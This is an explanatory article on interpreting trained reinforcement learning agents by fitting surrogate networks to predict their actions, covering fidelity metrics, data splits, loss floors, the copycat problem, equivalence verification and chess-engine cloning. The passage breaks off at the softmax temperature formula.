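# Explaining a trained agent by training a neural network to predict its actions

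## What does it mean to explain an agent by predicting its actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Agents can play video games, run lifts and steer simulated cars. Most recent agents store what they have learned in the numerical weights of a neural network, and a person who inspects those weights learns very little about why the agent chose a particular action. One alternative is to record what the agent does in a great many situations and train a second network to predict its next action from the same inputs. The second network is a copy of the agent's behaviour (papers also call it a student, surrogate, clone or proxy), and researchers hope that studying it will help explain the agent.

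At each step, an agent receives an observation, which is the information it gets about the state of its surroundings, and picks an action. The surroundings then change, and a reward follows. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes an early example, which Crites and Barto built to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The observation has 31 features, including which hall buttons people have pressed, the time since each press, the positions of the other cars, and whether the car is at the floor where somebody has waited longest. It does not include the number of people waiting on each floor. The agent has two possible actions, which are to stop or to carry on.

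The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability, based on what the agent observes and anything it remembers. Textbooks write it $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A policy can involve chance, or it can give a single action probability 1 in each state.

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It combines the input numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and ends in one score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, so that one can read them as probabilities. With photographs as inputs, the classes might be kinds of animal. With an agent's observations as inputs and its actions as classes, the same machinery predicts what the agent will do. (For a continuous action, such as a steering angle, the network predicts a number instead.)

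### Behavioural cloning and distillation

The simplest way to obtain a copy is behavioural cloning: supervised learning from recorded pairs of observation and action. A researcher lets the agent run, stores each observation $s$ with the action $a$ that the agent took, and collects the pairs in a data set $D$. The copy is a network $G$ with weights $\omega$. Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following sum small, in the notation of *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021):

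$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = \sum_{(s,a) \in D} -\log G_{\omega}(a \mid s)$$

Each term is a penalty for one recorded step. If the copy gave probability 0.9 to the action the agent took, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The formula does not include the agent's reward, weights, or anything the agent computed before it acted.

Behavioural cloning predates its use on artificial agents. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites early examples by Widrow (1964) and Pomerleau (1989). Pomerleau's system, ALVINN, learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. An artificial agent is more convenient to study than a human driver because it can run for as long as the researcher likes, and the researcher can often read the probability it gives each action as well as the action it chooses.

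Distillation trains the copy on those probabilities, not only on the action the agent chose. Suppose the lift agent gives 0.51 to stopping and 0.49 to carrying on. A recorded action would show only "stop", while the probabilities show that the decision was nearly a tie. *Policy Distillation* (2015), which brought the technique to reinforcement learning, traces it to earlier work on model compression, which aimed to transfer the knowledge in a large network to a smaller one.

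### Replacing, forecasting and explaining

A copy can serve three different purposes. One is compression, where a smaller copy replaces the agent. In *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a student network with 7% of its teacher's parameters did the task at least as well as the teacher. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a decision tree from 2022 with 1.1% as many parameters as the agent it imitates. Somebody who wants a replacement cares about task performance, meaning how well the copy does the job, and has no reason to mind if it sometimes chooses different actions from the agent.

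Other researchers want to forecast what an agent will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies how to predict, for example, whether an agent will turn left in five seconds, because an operator who knows in advance can step in before something dangerous happens. A forecast can draw on any evidence that helps, including the agent's internal state (everything it computes or remembers in choosing an action), and can be right without anyone understanding why. The copy of a teacher in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also serves as a forecaster. It reproduces the advice the teacher would give in states like those it trained on, but the paper calls such a copy unreliable as a policy for the task.

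The remaining purpose is to explain the agent. The copy is then judged by what a person can learn from it about the agent, which is much harder to measure than reward or predictive success. Researchers encountered this problem well before they began copying agents.

### Rule extraction and its two goals

In the late 1980s Gallant published a method for turning a simple neural network into a set of if-then rules, so that an expert system built on the network could explain its conclusions. A small field grew up around the idea, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave it four standards for judging its results. Fidelity is how often the rules give the same output as the network, which this report calls agreement. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct output. Consistency is whether the rules stay stable from one training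 run to the next, and comprehensibility is how easily a person can read them.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes Trepan, the method closest to present practice. Trepan uses only the network's outputs. It substitutes them for the true labels in the training data and grows a decision tree to fit them. At each branching point it also generates random inputs that meet the conditions leading to that point, and runs the network on those too. It then extends the tree where the largest share of inputs still gets a different class from the network's. On four data sets, covering heart disease, congressional votes and two problems in DNA analysis, the trees gave the same class as the network for between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples. They were somewhat less accurate than the networks on all four, but more accurate than trees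 that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data.

The procedure does not require a network that classifies patients or votes. In his thesis, Craven applied Trepan to Crites and Barto's lift agent, thereby using rule extraction to copy an agent. The practice has since spread, and Saulières counts 34 works that explain an agent's policy with a surrogate. Half use decision trees and the rest use graphs, programs, rules or equations, all of which a person can in principle read. A surrogate that is itself a neural network lacks this advantage. The way of scoring surrogates has hardly changed. *ReShap* (2026) uses the percentage of states in which surrogate and agent output the same action, which is Craven and Shavlik's definition with "states" in place of "test examples".

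Two of the four criteria, fidelity to the network and accuracy at the task, can conflict, as Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction*. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test cases correctly. Rules that match it on every case are also right 90 times, while rules that are right 95 times must differ from it on at least five cases. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules can't both match it and be correct. Zhou advised deciding what the rules are for. If the goal is an accurate system that people can read, the network is only a tool for producing it, and fidelity is irrelevant. If the goal is to understand the network, accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that outperform the network are unwelcome because they hide its faults.

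Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, applied this argument to agents. Building a white-box agent means producing a readable policy that collects a lot of reward, using the original agent as an aid that may later be discarded. Interpreting a black-box agent means keeping the original in service and using the copy as a "scientific instrument" for examining it. On Bewley's view, judging such an instrument by deploying it makes no more sense than sending sports-analysis software to play in a football match. If the lift agent neglects the top floor, a copy that serves that floor promptly is a worse explanation of the agent, even though it controls the lift better.

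The distinction between agreement and performance matters more for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's actions have no correct labels to check against. We can only add up the reward, and very different policies can earn the same total. Bewley cites his own earlier experiments, also from 2020, in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the actions in unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Craven found the reverse in 1996 with a network that predicted exchange rates. His tree matched the network's up-or-down predictions only about 80% of the time, but trading on the tree produced a profit curve very close to the network's, since most of the disagreements fell on days when the network predicted almost no change. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found simple surrogates that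 tracked a neural network closely but in several cases predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted to the data directly. Agreement and performance therefore need to be measured separately, and agreement is the relevant measure for explanation.

### From matching outputs to describing a process

However, there is a gap between Zhou's second goal, which is to understand the *working mechanism* of the network, and the advice to find rules that replicate its *behaviour* as faithfully as possible. Here, a mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that produces an output, and behaviour is the output itself. Behavioural cloning fits the copy only to outputs, as the formula above shows, but somebody who asks for an explanation usually wants to know about the process that produced them.

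Even a network that predicted every action correctly might compute those actions differently from the agent. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. They return the same answer for every $n$, but a correct description of how one works is false of the other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite set of tested points from surrogates that provably match it on every input in the domain. In practice, a cloned network comes with evidence only about tested points, so it may also act differently from the agent on other inputs. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a critique of one method for interpreting models, warns that surrogates in general may perform nearly as well as the original while reasoning differently, and concludes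 that it is best to leave the original model's structure alone.

That conclusion seems too strong to me as a general rule, because many questions about an agent do not concern its inner workings.

 What matters is which claim somebody makes on the strength of the copy, and three claims are worth keeping apart.

The weakest claim is that the copy predicts the agent's action. Matching the agent's actions on new observations is enough to support this claim, and someone who only wants to forecast those actions needs nothing more. The claim can be true for shallow reasons. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* includes the extreme case of a cloned driving policy that receives no observations, so it learns only how often the driver takes the action, not when.

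A stronger claim is that the copy responds to the same features of the input as the agent. The lift agent's observation contains both the time since each button press and a flag marking the longest wait. Suppose the agent compares the times, while the copy relies on the flag. The flag matches the times in every recording, so the agent and the copy always choose the same action. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene by deliberately changing one part of the input, such as flipping the flag while leaving the times unchanged, and then compare the two outputs. If the agent and the copy change their outputs in the same way under such edits, they show counterfactual agreement.

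The strongest claim is that the copy computes the action in the same way as the agent. Two networks could depend on the waiting times to the same degree even if one plans a route several floors ahead and the other applies a fixed threshold to each floor. Editing the inputs may not reveal this difference. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from inside both networks, so the researcher needs access to the agent's internal state as well as its choices.

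In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) set out a similar hierarchy for language models and measured the gaps between its levels. They asked eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted the sentences of each prompt one at a time and measured how much that preference shifted. For each pair of models they computed $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other's values explains. The median was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the shifts, so models that gave the same answer often relied on different sentences.

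The two models in a pair agreed on answers partly because both were right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that shared a true answer. The gap between answers and shifts also narrowed under this kind of comparison, and it reversed where both models answered correctly. An agent and its copy may likewise agree partly because, in many situations, one action is obviously best and any competent policy will take it.

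An internal resemblance between two models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism until someone shows that their outputs depend on the similar feature. Among the five open models, attention patterns (how much weight a model gives to each part of the prompt) were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90. But one model's attention accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in another's response to deleted sentences. Chlenski and colleagues compared models that different developers had trained separately, none of them a copy fitted to another, so their figures don't show how large the gaps would be between an agent and its clone. To measure those gaps, researchers have to run the same tests on both.

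## How is the copy trained and its agreement measured?

Researchers first run the agent and record its observations and actions. The *ReShap* experiments fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to agents for two Atari games and a simulated moon landing. Each agent played 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one run of the task, from the start to a win, a loss or a time limit.

While being recorded, an agent whose policy involves chance can either draw each action at random according to its probabilities or always take the most probable one. Suppose the agent goes left at a junction with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Drawing at random produces a mixture of lefts and rights, while taking the most probable action produces only lefts. A copy trained on the all-left record would imitate a more predictable agent. The researcher should therefore record the agent in the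 mode in which people use it, and report that mode.

### Splitting the record by episode

A copy can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so part of the record has to be kept out of training. Researchers usually split the record into three parts: a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for deciding when to stop, and a test set for the final score. Assigning individual steps to these sets at random can inflate the test score, because an agent's consecutive observations are almost identical. If frame 500 of a game is in the training set and frame 501 is in the test set, a copy that has memorised frame 500 will probably get frame 501 right too.

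The inflation can be large. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) describes a test of whether an object's velocity could be predicted from a model's internal activations. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. When the data was split frame by frame, $R^2$ was about 0.86, which the paper attributes entirely to neighbouring frames falling on opposite sides of the split.

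The remedy is to assign whole episodes to each set. *LeHami* (2026), a study of models that predict the motion of pendulums, keeps each episode in a single set, with 70% of the episodes in the training set and 15% in each of the other two sets. Within each set, every rod length has the same number of episodes. *FLINT* (2026) likewise keeps each of its 49 recorded drives in a single set, to keep near-duplicates of the validation frames out of training.

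Training on the first half of each episode and testing on the second half is not strict enough. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three ways of splitting the data for a network that separates the surface colours in an image from the lighting. The network scored 17.65 decibels (higher is better) with shuffled frames, 17.28 when it was trained on the earlier part of each scene and tested on the later part, and 16.16 when it was tested on new scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the score, because characters, materials and lighting persist through a scene. Similarly, the two halves of a game share a maze and a set of opponents.

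Whole episodes can also duplicate one another. If a deterministic agent always starts from the same position in a game without randomness, every episode will be identical and the test set will contain nothing new. The researcher can vary the starting positions and count how many test observations also occur in the training set. If the agent works under several distinct conditions, a stricter test leaves some of them out of the training data. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), which fits simple predictors to agents built on language models, separately reports how well a predictor does on fresh data from a condition it trained on and how well it does on conditions absent from its training.

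### The loss and its floor

The next choice is the label for each step: the chosen action, as in behavioural cloning, or the full probabilities, as in distillation. In the standard procedure, training then minimises the cross-entropy between agent and copy (other targets and losses change what the copy learns). For a single state $s$, with $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $G_\omega$ for the copy, the cross-entropy is

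$$H(\pi, G_\omega) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log G_\omega(a \mid s)$$

One visit to a state is enough to compute the cross-entropy if the agent's full action probabilities are available. If only its actions were recorded, each step gives just the behavioural-cloning penalty for the action taken, and the average penalty approaches the cross-entropy over many visits to the same state.

Adding and subtracting $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$ splits the loss into two parts:

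$$H(\pi, G_\omega) = \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)}_{\text{entropy of the agent}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{G_\omega(a \mid s)}}_{\text{KL divergence from agent to copy}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is. It does not depend on the copy's weights $\omega$, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the agent's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Training can therefore reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence, and the loss cannot fall below the agent's entropy.

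At the junction, the entropy is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3$, or about 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and no copy can have a lower expected loss. The table gives the results for four possible copies. "Top-choice accuracy" is how often the copy's most probable action matches the agent's action, and "sampled agreement" is how often the two match if the copy also samples its action.

| Copy's probabilities (left / right) | Top-choice accuracy | Sampled agreement | Loss (nats) | KL divergence |
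|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 (perfect copy) | 70% | 58% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 70% | 66% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 / 0 | 70% | 70% | infinite | infinite |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 30% | 49.6% | 0.701 | 0.090 |

The perfect copy predicts the agent's action only 70% of the time, because the agent goes right on 30% of visits and the observation doesn't indicate which ones. If the perfect copy samples its own action, the two match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The overconfident copy in the second row has the same top-choice accuracy and a *higher* sampled agreement, although it misrepresents the agent, and only the loss shows this error. In the last row, a copy that leans slightly the wrong way has a top-choice accuracy of 30%, yet its probabilities are closer to the agent's than the overconfident copy's are. Accuracy is the relevant measure for finding which action is most likely, but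 judging how firmly the agent prefers that action requires the divergence.

A loss is hard to interpret without knowing its floor, which is the agent's entropy. A loss of 0.765 could also come from a copy that gives the correct action a probability of only 0.47, if the agent is deterministic and so has zero entropy. A researcher with the agent's full action probabilities can compute the entropy and subtract it from the loss. If the agent outputs only actions, the researcher can estimate the entropy by running the agent repeatedly on the same stored observation.

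The floor applies only to new data. A large network can get below it on the training set by memorising, for example, that the agent happened to go right at step 4,012 and giving that action a probability near 1. The loss on the validation episodes then starts to rise, which is the usual signal to stop training. A researcher who monitored task performance might train for longer, since Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that a cloned policy often keeps getting better at its task while it increasingly overfits the data. They studied robots that learn from human demonstrations, where the aim is better performance. For a copy meant to explain the agent, the validation loss is the better guide.

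### Baselines for accuracy

An accuracy of 95% means little unless we know how well a predictor could do while ignoring the observation. The simplest such predictor always predicts the agent's most common action. At the junction it reaches 70%, which is also the highest accuracy possible there, so accuracy in that one state cannot show that a copy has learned anything about the agent beyond its favourite direction. In an extreme case from *ReShap*, two agents trained with the A2C algorithm each took a single action throughout their recorded episodes of an Atari game. Every surrogate the researchers could fit matched these agents trivially, and *ReShap* draws no conclusion from the match.

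A stronger baseline repeats the agent's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give the example of a simulated car that waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. A policy that ignores the image and repeats the last action makes one mistake in the whole sequence. If the wait lasts 300 frames, the policy is right 99.7% of the time, but a car under its control would never move.

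Researchers call this the copycat problem, and Wen and colleagues explain when to expect it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of recorded steps at which past actions fail to predict the next one, and count each failure as an error of 1. The copycat's average error is then $\varepsilon$. Training will favor the copycat whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the average error of the policy that would earn the most reward, and that policy always has some error because observations are complicated and demonstrations are noisy. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, but it also applies to explanation. A copy that responds to the traffic light but makes small errors at many steps can have a higher loss than one that only repeats past actions.

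A copy can still learn to repeat the agent's previous action when past actions are left out of its inputs. Wen and colleagues report that networks commonly learn to recover those actions from a series of recent observations. Held-out episodes don't expose the problem, because the agent repeats itself there too. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) likewise argues that the fault is not overfitting, since training and validation loss are both low. The problem has persisted despite early remedies. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) cite evidence that a simple network using the car's own state can outperform elaborate driving systems, and they criticise the usual tests because the recorded routes depend so heavily on how the car was already moving.

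A researcher can measure the danger by training a small network on past actions alone and reporting its score next to the copy's. The baseline $B$ and the ceiling $C$ also allow a more informative score than the raw accuracy $A$:

$$\frac{A - B}{C - B}$$

If the baseline is right 90% of the time, the ceiling is 95% and the copy reaches 93%, the copy has achieved 60% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

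For continuous actions, $R^2$ already includes one baseline, since always predicting the average action scores zero. *DreamTest* (2026) trained a model to predict how an agent would behave in situations where it might fail. On test episodes, the model's predictions of the agent's actions had an $R^2$ of 0.82 for a parking task, 0.79 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a small car that steers by camera. These values were high enough for the paper's purpose of ranking situations by how likely the agent was to fail in them, but they do not show how well a baseline that repeats the previous action would score.

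### Which states should count?

The average loss weights each state by how often it occurs in the record, so accurate predictions in many routine states can hide failures in the few states that decide the outcome. Suppose the test set has 1,000 states, of which 50 are critical, and the copy gets 40 of the critical ones wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 96% overall but only 20% on the critical states.

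To report the second figure, the researcher needs a rule for identifying critical states. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes them as states where the choice of action greatly affects the agent's total reward over the episode. One common measure of a state's importance is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that the agent's network gives to the available actions, and a state counts as critical if the gap exceeds a threshold. If the scores are estimates of future reward, a large gap suggests that a wrong choice would greatly reduce the reward, but if they are probabilities, it shows only that the agent strongly prefers one action, and the choice may not affect the reward.

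The copycat baseline, a network trained on past actions, can also help choose test frames. Wen and colleagues used its errors to find keyframes, such as the moment when a traffic light turns green, and gave them more weight in training. The same frames can serve as a separate test set, on which agreement shows whether the copy can predict changes in the agent's behaviour as well as its continuation.

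Bewley points out that the agreement score can depend on whether it is measured on states the agent visits or states the copy would visit. If the copy takes control, its first deviation leads to a different next state, and eventually each may face situations the other never does. Bewley regards the agent's own states as the obvious default for interpretation, but says researchers could select "interesting" states if they have a particular question about the agent.

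Fidelity scores from different papers may measure different things, so it helps to check the definition before comparing them. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" for a test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent then performs. That test involves no copy, and its results are not comparable with agreement scores.

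### Agreement and task performance

The moon-landing task in *ReShap* shows how far agreement and task performance can diverge. For one of the agents, a decision tree chose the same action in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%, but when each took over the landing, the tree collected 45.6% of the agent's reward and the regression 198.4%. *ReShap* concludes that reward should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a replacement, but for an explanation, Zhou's argument supports putting agreement first. The regression's result also contradicts the common assumption, found for example in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), that a clone can perform only as well as its demonstrator.

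Reward depends on long chains of actions, which makes it difficult to see where a copy gained or lost. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), Eshbaugh separated the two measures in a simpler setting, with networks that predict a number. The design has three models for each data set. A neural network learns from the data. A baseline linear model also learns from the data. A linear surrogate learns only from the network's outputs. Eshbaugh scores agreement with a quantity called the linearity score, where $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate:

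$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

This is $R^2$ with the network's output $f(x)$ in place of the true answer. The ordinary $R^2$, which uses the true answer, measures performance.

A first experiment checked that the score behaves sensibly. The data followed the curve $y = x \sin x$ with some noise, on which a straight line is useless. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, while the surrogate's agreement and performance were both about −0.01. The second experiment used real data on the cost of medical insurance:

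| Model | $R^2$ on the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate's agreement with the network was 0.92, yet it predicted the costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. An agreement of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's output unmatched. The network's lead over the linear model was only nine percentage points of the variation in the costs, so the unmatched part could contain nearly all of that lead. Eshbaugh gives no spread over repeated training runs for these figures, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve some caution.

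In the third experiment, Eshbaugh trained the models on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on that range and on the richest and poorest tenths. The surrogate's agreement with the network was about 0.65 both in the middle range and among the richest, even though the surrogate went from clearly less accurate than the network to somewhat more accurate. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.199 larger. Among the richest, the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's was 0.086 smaller than that.

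These were linear surrogates of small networks, and a neural copy would usually match an agent more closely. Even so, the remaining disagreement should be compared, as Eshbaugh did, with the difference between the agent and a simpler policy. If an agent differs from a crude rule of thumb in only 3% of states, a copy with 97% agreement may have learned only the rule of thumb.

### Agreement on a sample and equivalence on every input

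A copy with a perfect test score may still sometimes disagree with the agent. If the true rate of disagreement is $r$, the chance that the copy matches the agent on all $n$ independent test cases is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $r \approx 3/n$. So after 150 independent episodes without a mismatch, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of episodes contain one. The calculation counts episodes because the steps within an episode are not independent. The bound covers only episodes like those in the test, and agreement can fail in new situations.

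For proofs that cover every input in a stated range, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, set out two definitions of equivalence. Two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ are *$\varepsilon$-equivalent* on a set of inputs $X$ if their outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere in it:

$$\|f_1(x) - f_2(x)\|_p < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

They are *Top-1 equivalent* if both give the highest score to the same class for every $x$ in $X$. Neither property guarantees the other. If an agent gives stopping a probability of 0.51 and its copy gives it 0.49, the probabilities are very close, but their most probable actions differ.

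For a very small network, testing every possible input can prove that the copy agrees with the original. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) translates a tiny network, whose inputs are all either −1 or +1, into another kind of model and compares the two on all $2^D$ combinations of its $D$ inputs. If all 31 features of the lift agent's observation were yes-or-no values, a computer could test all of the roughly 2.1 billion combinations. Testing every input is infeasible for the Atari agents in *ReShap*, which receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits.

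Larger cases require reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once, which is computationally hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero), finding an input where the outputs differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete. Such an input can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence.

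Equivalence can still be proved for particular networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that pushes a region of inputs through both networks layer by layer and tracks a bound on how much the two can differ. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits the region in half and repeats the analysis on each half. On networks for recognising handwritten digits, it proved $\varepsilon$-equivalence for 352 test queries, against 175 for the best competing tool. The conditions were favourable because the second network was made by pruning the first, so their weights were similar, and each query covered only small changes to a given image. Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input space typically impossible to prove, because pruning changes the network's behaviour and the property is false. A copy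 trained from scratch has different weights throughout, and perhaps a different number of layers, so the layer-by-layer comparison has much less similarity to exploit.

Later work has not removed the limits on size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that check a network's code, and places networks of 64 to 512 neurons, some of them from reinforcement learning, at the upper limit of what those tools can handle. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) handles large models, but it proves that two programs implement the same network by rewriting one sequence of operations into the other. An agent and its copy are not two implementations of the same network, so this method does not apply to them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives more reason for hope in the long run, reporting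 that general-purpose solvers for one important class of these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

Teuber and colleagues also propose a weaker guarantee that seems better suited to agents. It requires the two networks to agree only on inputs where the original gives some class a probability of at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.9$, the guarantee would cover states where the agent is nearly certain but not the junction, where its preferred action has a probability of only 0.7. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 guarantees of this kind, while the leading general-purpose tool proved 18. In these pairs, too, one network was a pruned version of the other.

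## How do the prediction target, the loss and the network's size change what is learned?

Two networks trained to copy the same agent from the same recorded situations can learn different things if one predicts the agent's action and the other predicts how highly the agent rates each action. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of this kind. It trained networks to copy Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. Before it moves, Stockfish searches through many possible continuations and evaluates the positions they lead to. The networks trained to copy it are transformers, the type of network used in language models, and they do no search.

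Ruoss and colleagues built a data set, ChessBench, by taking the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and removing duplicates. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning from each position, and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move in it. Let $V(s)$ be its value for position $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ its value for playing move $a$ there, both as win percentages. The best move, $a^*(s)$, is the one with the highest $Q$. ChessBench contains about 530 million position values, almost as many best moves, and 15.3 billion move values.

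### Three targets for one engine

A copy trained by behavioural cloning receives the position and gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. Its loss for one position is the usual penalty on the move Stockfish prefers, and it plays the legal move with the highest probability:

$$-\log G_\omega(a^*(s)\mid s)$$

A copy can instead predict the value of the position. For this target, Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into equal bins, usually 128, and the network gives each bin $z$ a probability. The label $q(z)$ puts most of its weight on the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate, and the loss is the cross-entropy between label and prediction:

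$$-\sum_z q(z)\log G_\omega(z\mid s)$$

This network outputs an expected win percentage, not a move. To choose a move, a short program tries each legal one, runs the network on the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest expected win percentage.

To predict the value of each move, the network receives the move together with the position, and the loss has the same form:

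$$-\sum_z q(z)\log G_\omega(z\mid s,a)$$

The program then plays the legal move with the highest expected value. With either kind of value target, it makes this final comparison outside the network, so studying the network's activations would not reveal the comparison.

Ruoss and colleagues compared the targets using networks with 9 million parameters and the positions from one million games:

| Target | Stockfish's best move chosen | Puzzles solved | Rank correlation |
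|---|---|---|---|
| Best move (behavioural cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.116 |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.215 |
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 0.259 |

To solve a puzzle, the copy has to play the entire winning sequence. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, compares the copy's ranking of all the legal moves with Stockfish's. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs of moves that both rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.116 means that the clone orders about 56% of pairs as Stockfish does, and 0.259 means about 63%, compared with 50% for random ordering. So a copy can find Stockfish's first choice in well over half of positions and still predict poorly how Stockfish ranks the other moves. Some of the disagreement may be unimportant, because many legal moves are about equally good and Stockfish's quick estimates of them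 are noisy.

The comparison favours the move-value target because it gets more labels from the same games. Each position has one best move and one overall value, but about 30 legal moves, each with its own value. One million games therefore yield 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million labels for each of the other two targets. To remove this advantage, Ruoss and colleagues retrained all three copies on 40 million labels each and had them play one another. They report the results in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76% of the available game points.

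| Target | Elo relative to the clone, same games | Elo relative to the clone, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the position | +257 | +264 |
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two value targets perform equally well within the margins of error, which are about 22 points. Move values therefore did better than position values earlier because they came with more labels, although the move-value copy still ranked moves better. The number of labels doesn't explain why the clone did worse than the position-value copy, because those two had almost the same number in both comparisons. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a best-move label contains less information than a value, and expect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

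### What a one-hot label hides

A best-move label is one-hot, giving one move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. Suppose Stockfish rates three moves at 61%, 60.9% and 5%. The label is the same as if it had rated them at 61%, 20% and 5%, so it omits both the near-tie at the top and the order of the two rejected moves. If the top two moves had equal ratings, ChessBench would pick one arbitrarily, and the clone would learn to predict the tie-break.

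A clone may still spread its probability over several moves, because it trains on many similar positions with different labels. Its probabilities reflect how often each move ranks first in similar positions, so a move that always ranks a close second would get a probability near zero.

The same problem arose when *Policy Distillation* (2015) trained student networks to copy agents that play Atari games. These agents, called deep Q-networks (DQNs), estimate the future reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate. The paper compared three losses. The first uses only the action the agent rates highest, the second is the squared error between the agent's and the student's estimates, and the third is the KL divergence between their action probabilities, with a softmax turning the agent's estimates into probabilities.

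Squared error takes all of the agent's value estimates into account, but it gives little weight to the small differences that decide the action. Suppose the agent's estimates for three actions are 2.00, 1.99 and 1.90. A copy that swaps the first two has a squared error of 0.0002 but takes the wrong action. If a copy instead overestimates all three by 0.5, its squared error is 0.75, but it still takes the right action. Such near-ties are common in Atari games, because an agent that acts many times a second can usually delay an action slightly without losing reward.

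The softmax has a setting called the temperature, $\tau$ (unrelated to Kendall's $\tau$), which controls how strongly differences between the estimates $q_a$ affect the probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(q_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(q_b/\tau)}$$

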